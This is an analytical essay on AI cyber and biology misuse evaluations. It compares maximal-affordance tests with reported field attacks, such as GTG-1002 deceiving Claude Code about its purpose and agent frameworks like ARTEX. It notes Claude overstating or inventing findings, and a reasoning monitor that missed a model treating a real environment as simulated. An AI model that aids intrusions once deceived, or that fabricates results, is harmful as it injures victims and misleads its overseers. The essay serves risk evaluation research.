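Better monitoring could ease the conflict. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Evaluators can't leave such filters on during a test, because they would also block the hacking being measured. They could instead use a monitor that blocks only attacks on targets outside the range. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks where the traffic is going would be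 harder to mislead in this way.

A perfect monitor would prevent the harm, but the evaluator would not learn whether the blocked action would have worked. To measure deception, an evaluator could recruit people who agree to review code or answer messages over several months without knowing which code or messages come from a model. These recruits would probably be more suspicious than ordinary maintainers, so their refusals would not show that real maintainers would also refuse. Without such a study, an evaluator who reports that a model failed offline has to allow a wider safety margin for what an attacker could do online.

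## What attackers observed in the field have used

The attackers in the cases below had no limits on their internet access. Several used it to steal passwords, and some used stolen AI accounts to run their attacks. Reports of such cases let evaluators compare their test conditions with what real attackers had.

### A state group using Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports "a handful" of confirmed break-ins among roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

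The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The group built a scaffold that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of the model and kept track of the results. The tools connected to the model were mostly ordinary open-source security software, such as network scanners and password crackers. The model could also control a browser and run commands on machines set up for security testing. The group mainly wrote code to connect these tools, so its software was much like what Kali Linux provides in a test, plus a custom scaffold.

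Claude's safeguards were on, but the operators deceived it about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People still chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a human operator's.

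The 80% to 90% estimate is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and does not define a unit of tactical work. A few minutes of human judgement may also have mattered more than hours of scanning, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which a novice might not have been able to do.

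Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own logs. It also did not say which version of Claude the group used, so outsiders cannot compare the attack with that model's test scores. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the group may have used other models for some of the work.

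Anthropic concluded that groups with less experience and fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The case is poor evidence for that, because GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally run.

### Criminals and a lone hacktivist

Cases from 2026 provide better evidence about smaller attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

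One attacker, GTG-50029, was a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which let a program use a model with the usage billed to the key's owner. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took data, including records of party donors and members. At least four of the websites had a previously undocumented flaw, which the hacktivist exploited with Claude's help.

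GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. They collected exposed passwords and access tokens in bulk and usually began their attacks with those. In one attack, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic writes that such operators often don't understand the systems they have entered and leave the details to the AI.

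These methods sometimes fail. A third criminal, the Russian-speaking extortionist GTG-50020, stole API keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen approaches, but none worked.

### An intrusion at an internet provider

Microsoft described a case in December 2026 that does not depend on a model developer's records. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an intruder reached an internet provider's subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, and had planted backdoors on three more servers within 13 minutes.

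One address the hacked machines contacted hosted a console for CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform built for authorised security testing. The console links the attack to the tool but does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) reports that, in Microsoft's view, the speed of the adjustments after unexpected failures strongly suggested AI help, but that the evidence does not establish full autonomy. Microsoft saw similar patterns in seven other intrusions but has not confirmed that they used the same tool.

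The seven minutes cannot be compared directly with the 15.4 hours of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run at Zero Energy, because they are counted from a point when the intruder could already run commands on a server. Any earlier preparation is unknown.

### The cases beside a test

The table compares four of the cases with AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra at Zero Energy. "Not reported" means the published accounts don't cover the point.

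| | GTG-1002 | Hacktivist | ShinyHunters affiliates | Internet provider case | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Claude accounts | Claude, on stolen keys | Claude, partly on victims' keys | Not reported | Supplied for testing |
| Safeguards faced | On, partly evaded | Presumably on | Presumably on | Not reported | Off |
| Software | Open-source tools, custom scaffold | Public attack framework, own scanner | Own tools for finding exposed credentials | CyberStrikeAI | Kali Linux |
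| Knowledge of the target | Mostly discovered by the model | Mostly discovered during the campaign | Stolen passwords and tokens | Configuration files on the first server | The objective and little else |
| Human skill | Professional team | One person, able to build tools | Mixed | Not reported | No operator |
| Time | Sessions over several days | About a month | About three hours for one takeover | 13 minutes to reach three more servers | Median of 15.4 hours |
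| Defences met | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Rejected logins, blocked connections | Automated protection, no security team |
| Outcome | A handful of break-ins among 30 targets | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Over a terabyte from one victim | Subscriber records accessed | 12 successes in 12 runs |

The hacktivist succeeded against a third of the targets, but that rate is not comparable to a success rate in a test, because the hacktivist chose the targets and could spend as long as necessary on each or move on to an easier one.

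### Which assumptions the cases support

Most of the attackers in these cases relied on ordinary security software, which supports giving it to models in tests. The cases also suggest that evaluators should give even a low-skilled attacker a good scaffold. ARTEX, a free framework in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert described in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). After GitHub no longer hosted it, researchers found 7,596 new ARTEX consoles online, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). That count doesn't measure attacks, but it is evidence that the tool was still easy to get after the original was removed. An attacker profile written in June that gave novices only a chat window would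 have been out of date by autumn.

Starting a test with a stolen password is also realistic, because the ShinyHunters affiliates usually had one. AISI's planned runs from inside the network would represent this kind of access. An offline test leaves out the search for exposed passwords. In one case in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), an agent went from searching public code for such secrets to taking data from a company's cloud in five minutes.

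Small token budgets look much less realistic, because attackers who steal AI access don't pay for it. Their victims' bills have sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). That would pay for nearly 600 median-cost runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at Zero Energy. RAND's amateur could have far more computing power than a $1,000 budget suggests, at least until the owner noticed the theft.

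A stolen key, however, does not normally switch off a hosted model's safeguards. The cyber attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Testing the strongest model with safeguards off therefore assumes better access than these attackers had. But attackers can also combine models. Google found an exposed server with a program called exploit_agent, connected to several frontier models and to others running locally. The program studied software patches to find the flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks without a person approving each one. CyberGym's level 3, which gives the model the patch, is therefore realistic for this kind of attacker.

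Tests without a human operator match only some real attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 177 attacks in 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of them, the AI carried out attack work itself, at least semi-autonomously, and in the other 98 it assisted a person. The autonomous share was much smaller in 2025, at 13 of 80. Anthropic says a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it reported.

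People also use the models for more than complete attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of the accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A test that scores only complete attacks could miss the help models give with making these tools.

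It is less clear how little skill an attacker needs. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. The hacktivist in Anthropic's cases built a scanner and a search engine for stolen data, but it is hard to tell how much of this the person could have done without Claude. Another group, GTG-10007, included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, which the group could test on copies of the products in its own lab. This case is good evidence for attacker profiles like Magic's talented computer science student, but weak evidence about someone with no training.

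The cases provide the least evidence about strong defences. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. They can often succeed without hiding their activity. Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts in one campaign and still gained privileged access in under three hours. This supports allowing many attempts in a test, at least for attackers who don't need to stay hidden. But some do try to hide, such as a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report that used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

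None of this shows how often a model would break into a network as well protected as Zero Energy. Attackers who can succeed against less protected companies have little reason to attack such a network.

### Biology

There is much less evidence of biological misuse. Anthropic published five cases in September 2026 and believed it was the first private company to share such evidence. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It considered the work worrying because the results could be used for weapons as well as medicine, and because the users had hidden their identity or location.

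| Case | Work | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application to study making a virus more harmful | Blocked the original request | Later edited research outputs and wrote software for the platform involved |
| 2 | Plans for research on bird flu in mammals | Confined the user to two weak models | Mostly clerical help with data, planning and writing |
| 3 | Grant application on how a group of viruses evades immunity | Did not block it | Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
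| 4 and 5 | Computer design of venoms and toxins | Mostly did not intervene, by design | Help with design software and, in one case, progress reports |

None of the five cases involved a known attack or a finished weapon. Anthropic does not regard them as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

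These users differ greatly from the novices in Active Site's trial. They had scientific training, and at least some had laboratories, so they could use a model mainly to save time on planning, analysis and writing. Zhang's proposed test of whether models help trained biologists with planning fits them much better. The platform in the first case also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so a test of one model with its safeguards on would understate the help its users could get.

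The cases provide almost no evidence about novices. Anthropic's biological safeguards are meant mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so a novice's blocked request might never have become a published case. There is even less evidence about chemistry, because the report has no separate category for chemical weapons, although two of its cases involve toxins.

### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

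Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel rather than typical. Even a complete list of its cases would include only the attackers it caught, who may be noisier or more careless than those it missed. ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, exposed some of their own servers and passwords.

The companies that publish these reports also have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic was planning to go public when its September report appeared (WDBO, 2026). A dramatic case can make a model look powerful or make its developer look negligent, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Google and Microsoft sell security products and may benefit if customers worry about AI attacks. Independent confirmation would help, but *AI Hacking Incidents* found two or more independent publishers for only 57 of its 289 attacks since 2023. The model's name was public for only 119, so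 most cases can't be matched to a test result.

Developers can't observe open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines. Investigators may find traces on a victim's network, but these often don't identify the model. Google learned which kinds of models exploit_agent used because its operator had left the server exposed. So the small number of reported attacks with open-weight models is weak evidence that attackers rarely use them.

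The same applies to Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The company credits its safeguards, but Mythos was also available only to selected organisations, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. For example, a developer with a 10% chance of detecting each case, independently of the others, would miss all of five cases 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). An evaluator would need an estimate of how much misuse the developer detects to draw a firmer conclusion from an absence of reports. Developers could produce one by having testers imitate attackers on ordinary accounts and publishing how many of the testers were caught.

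## Whether tests with maximal affordances overstate the risk

Few attackers in the published cases had a setup as good as the one AISI gave the Astra models. Most used weaker models or models with safeguards on, and many chose easy targets. Critics of maximal-affordance tests argue that they therefore measure a danger that hardly anyone could bring about. Defenders of the tests reply that a handful of capable attackers may be enough to cause the harm.

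### Why most attackers would fall short of the test

Someone who wants to misuse a frontier model usually has to start with the public version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, OpenAI said of the Zero Energy result that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model has stricter safeguards against riskier cyber help, and that wider access requires an extra security check.

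An attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to know enough to direct the model, learn something about the target, find a way in and finish before anyone responds. If the attacker had an independent one-in-three chance of overcoming each obstacle, they would overcome all four only about once in 80 attempts.

Many attackers also have easier methods that work well enough. A criminal with a stolen password, for example, has little use for a model that can do original research on Windows protocols. In its annual report for 2026, the NCSC expects AI to enhance and scale existing tactics more than to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

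Success rates in the field are far below the Astra models' perfect record. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine, or roughly 4%. In another campaign, Storm-0940 tried to reach more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 break-ins, or about 7%. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the 2,250 figure counts attempted sign-ins, though some accounts treat all 2,250 as victims.

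Both rates are minimums, and neither campaign used the same model or faced the same defences as the test. The rates also measure success per target. Vapor Panda failed against most of its targets but still got into nine organisations, which may be enough for a spy agency.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh has also cautioned that the Zero Energy test does not prove that today's AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

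### A risk assessment that goes beyond the score

Two Cisco researchers, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), give the fullest statement of the critics' position in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard and helps with part of the frequency estimate, but it doesn't measure whether attackers will want to use the capability or how much damage they would do with it.

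They suggest that attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it enables new kinds of attack and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

To show how this changes a conclusion, they wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an operation, such as how to search a Linux system for passwords. They worded the questions neutrally and ran each test five times. For comparison, they also gave the models openly malicious requests from an existing benchmark, HarmBench:

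| Model | Complied with HarmBench requests | Complied with neutral questions | Answered neutral questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, because the help mainly speeds up known techniques for people who already have technical knowledge. It doesn't cut costs dramatically or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack. Someone who saw only the last two columns, however, might consider the models dangerous.

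I find this reasoning persuasive for the chatbots they tested, but the rating is a judgement without a numerical scale, so another team could apply the same factors and reach a different rating. The table also weakens part of the critics' case, because models that refused most openly malicious requests answered nearly all the neutral ones. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves conclude that refusals cannot prevent this kind of misuse. Safeguards hinder a long autonomous attack much more than they hinder someone who asks for help one small step at a time.

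David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument implies that a capability test alone cannot show that a system is dangerous either, even if the results look alarming.

### Attack statistics from 2023 and 2024

Lukošiūtė and Swanda support their scepticism with figures on phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write such messages cheaply and fluently, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, a sharp drop when a provider of free web addresses shut down, and then stable numbers up to the third quarter of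 2024. Apparently, the difficulty of writing messages had not been limiting the amount of phishing.

They draw a similar lesson from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small calculated changes that make a vision system misclassify them. One founding paper had more than 18,000 citations by the time they wrote, yet they knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the method to cause harm in a working system, and people who wanted to fool cameras wore masks instead.

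The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they count attacks, so they would not show whether each message had become more likely to succeed. They also cast doubt on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own framework, because AI-written phishing appeared to meet most of their criteria for adoption and they still saw little of it. If the criteria were wrong in this case, they could also fail to predict adoption in others.

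The statistics also predate the tools that attackers used in 2026. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that AI agents still needed custom scaffolding and "immense skill to build", and that attackers might adopt them more widely if this changed. It changed about a year and a half later with ARTEX, a scaffold that attackers can download and connect to a model of their choice. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX, and that the attackers stole about 8.2 million records.

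Most ARTEX users do not use the strongest models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' systems it analysed. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails when users describe the work as security testing. The critics are therefore right that a test of Astra without safeguards doesn't represent these attackers, but neither would a test with safeguards. The closest match would be a cheap model that rarely refuses, running in a free scaffold.

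### What a model adds to existing tools

A model can be very capable and still add little risk, if attackers could do the same things without it. Zhang takes the idea of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues (2024) and defines it as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with existing tools alone

Attackers can already use vulnerability scanners, fuzzers and hired specialists for hacking, and textbooks, web search and trained colleagues for biology. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend measuring how well attackers do without AI and with the software they already use.

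Tests with maximal affordances rarely compare models with human experts who have the same tools. AISI did not report how a team of experts with the same Kali Linux machine would have done at Zero Energy, so the 12 successes in 12 runs measure capability but not marginal risk. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route through the network, which suggests that the models did something difficult even for specialists. But the reviewers were assessing a design, and specialists who spent weeks trying to break in might have found a route.

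The answer also depends on the baseline, and Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on one. Comparing a new model with web search alone credits it with help that older models already provide. If the baseline includes every model already released, each small step can look harmless while the total risk grows, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged about gpt-oss.

A model can also add risk by making existing attacks cheaper. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 METR analysis which found that, on tasks both AI and people could complete, AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour. Criminals might then attack small businesses that had not been worth the effort. A test that measures only whether the model succeeds would not measure this saving, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend reporting costs as well.

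### When a few capable attackers are enough

For the worst harms, what most attackers can do may matter very little. A single successful release of a dangerous virus could kill a great many people, even if every other attempt failed. Such an attacker is usually described as having a laboratory, trained staff and patience, so a test that gives a model expert prompts and good software is closer to this attacker's conditions than to a novice's.

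The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover suffered more than $260 million in direct losses from a single cyberattack in 2025, Boston 25 News reports. AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. These cases are only weak evidence of marginal risk, though, because an AI-assisted attack might have succeeded without AI.

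Lukošiūtė and Swanda take this argument seriously. In their framework, a highly capable attacker who wants to cause great harm is a reason to expect more serious consequences. They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They agree that frameworks like theirs leave things out, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to work on.

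Safeguards also stop being a barrier if someone steals a model's weights. This mainly strengthens the case for maximal tests when the attacker is a state, since few others could carry out the theft. If the thief published the weights, the case would be stronger for novices too.

Other affordances spread after a model's release. Naptime and ARTEX both gave existing models better scaffolds than those models had at launch. Infosecurity Magazine reports that other versions of ARTEX now circulate, including one called ScopeWeaver and a commercial edition. If an evaluator gives a model only what novices have today, attackers may soon be better equipped than the test assumed.

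### The forecast for open models in 2027

Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's, probably during 2027. Help Net Security reports that he based this on a lag of four to six months between the best closed models and open ones. Despite his caution about Zero Energy, he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

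In July 2026, AISI published a slightly wider range for the lag, four to seven months. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On the cyber ranges, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. GPT-6.2 Astra became publicly available in mid-November 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, a comparable open model would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

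This date is much less certain than the calculation makes it look. AISI compared the open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. It warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The lag could also be shorter than measured, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The forecast can be checked before that date, because if the lag held, an open model should have matched the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

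If the forecast is right, a test of a closed model with maximal affordances overstates what a novice can do with it now, but gives defenders some months' notice of what a novice may be able to download. Even with the downloaded model, the novice would still have to get into a network and avoid its defenders.

### Total successes and the worst case

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that in one year novices make 1,000 attempts at serious attacks, criminal groups make 50 and state teams make five. Each type of attacker has a different success rate, and a maximal test of the model they all use gives a score of 60%:

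| Attacker | Attempts | Real success rate | Expected successes | Expected successes at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 600 |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 10% | 5 | 30 |
| State teams | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total | 1,055 | | 9.5 | 633 |

Applying the maximal score to every attacker overstates the number of successful attacks by a factor of about 67. Nearly all the error comes from the novices. For the state teams, the estimate is only half an attack too high.

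If the five state attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Using the maximal score instead of the real rate gives 99%. The score is therefore useless for predicting the total but quite good for judging whether a state will succeed at least once. However, the attempts might not be independent, because the state teams might all rely on the same software flaw. If a single patch could stop them all, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would be only 50%.

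The size of the overstatement also depends on how much damage each success does. Suppose a novice's success costs the victim $100,000, a criminal group's costs $5 million and a state's costs $1 billion. The expected damage is then about $2.5 billion, and applying the maximal score to every attacker gives an estimate of $3.2 billion, only 27% too high. If every success did the same damage, the estimate would again be 67 times too high. People who worry about catastrophes and people who worry about everyday crime can therefore reasonably disagree about how misleading the same score is.

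Marginal risk also complicates the worst case. Suppose the three success rates would have been 0.1%, 8% and 48% without the model. The expected number of successes would still have been 7.4, and the chance of at least one state success would still have been about 96%. Withholding the model would hardly have reduced that chance, because the states had other ways to succeed.

Biology could be very different. If five well-equipped groups each lacked one specialist, the model might raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds would then rise from about 5% to 41%. The argument about rare, capable attackers is strongest when they lack something the model can supply.

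The novice rate matters even when states cause most of the damage. If it rose from 0.2% to 2%, perhaps because someone published a better free AI agent, the expected total would rise from 9.5 to 27.5. The maximal score could stay at 60%, so an evaluator who reported only that score would miss the change.

### Reporting a score for each attacker

The obvious remedy is to publish several scores, each from a test whose affordances match a stated attacker profile. Zhang's profiles could supply the descriptions. For the three attackers in the example, the tests might look like this:

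| Profile | What the test supplies | What remains most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The public model with safeguards on, and separately the best open model without refusals; a free agent and web search | How real novices would behave, and how often rare successes occur |
| Criminal group | A custom scaffold, a stolen password, many attempts and a monitored network | How quickly the defenders would react |
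| State team | Safeguards off, fine-tuning, inside documents and skilled operators | What private tools and data the state has |

Computing for twelve runs of each of the three profiles would cost only about $6,000 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. Staff time would cost far more, since the state test needs skilled operators and the criminal test needs defenders. Each network, prompt and scaffold also takes work to build, and outside evaluators often have less than a week with a new model.

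A dozen runs would also reveal little about novices. Even if all 12 failed, the result would be compatible with a 22% success rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2% would take about 1,500 runs, all failures, and cost roughly $250,000. Those runs would still use a model with a fixed set of prompts, so they wouldn't capture how a person might misunderstand an answer or give up. Trials with people would be more realistic, but they would need even more participants than the laboratory trials that have already struggled to detect a doubling.

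No capability test can measure how many people will attempt an attack. A free tool might raise the number of novice attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing the success rate. Estimating the number of attempts would require evidence from police, security companies and model providers, whose records miss many attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore want closer cooperation between researchers and security teams, especially as attackers move to open models that developers cannot monitor.

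Separate scores could also let a developer make a risky release look safe by advertising the low novice score and mentioning the state score in an appendix. Fixing the profiles before testing, as Zhang proposes, would make this harder. I would also require the maximal score in every report, because it depends least on guesses about who the attackers are and goes out of date more slowly than the novice score. For an open-weight model, it should count most in the release decision, since the developer can't take the weights back when novices get better tools.

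Publishing the full set of scores is also risky. If a biology report showed that one affordance took novices from near-certain failure to frequent success, novices could learn from it which affordance to seek. An evaluator could publish the profiles and broad ranges of scores, and give the details only to governments and to developers who need them for their safeguards. Outsiders would then be less able to check whether the tests matched the profiles.
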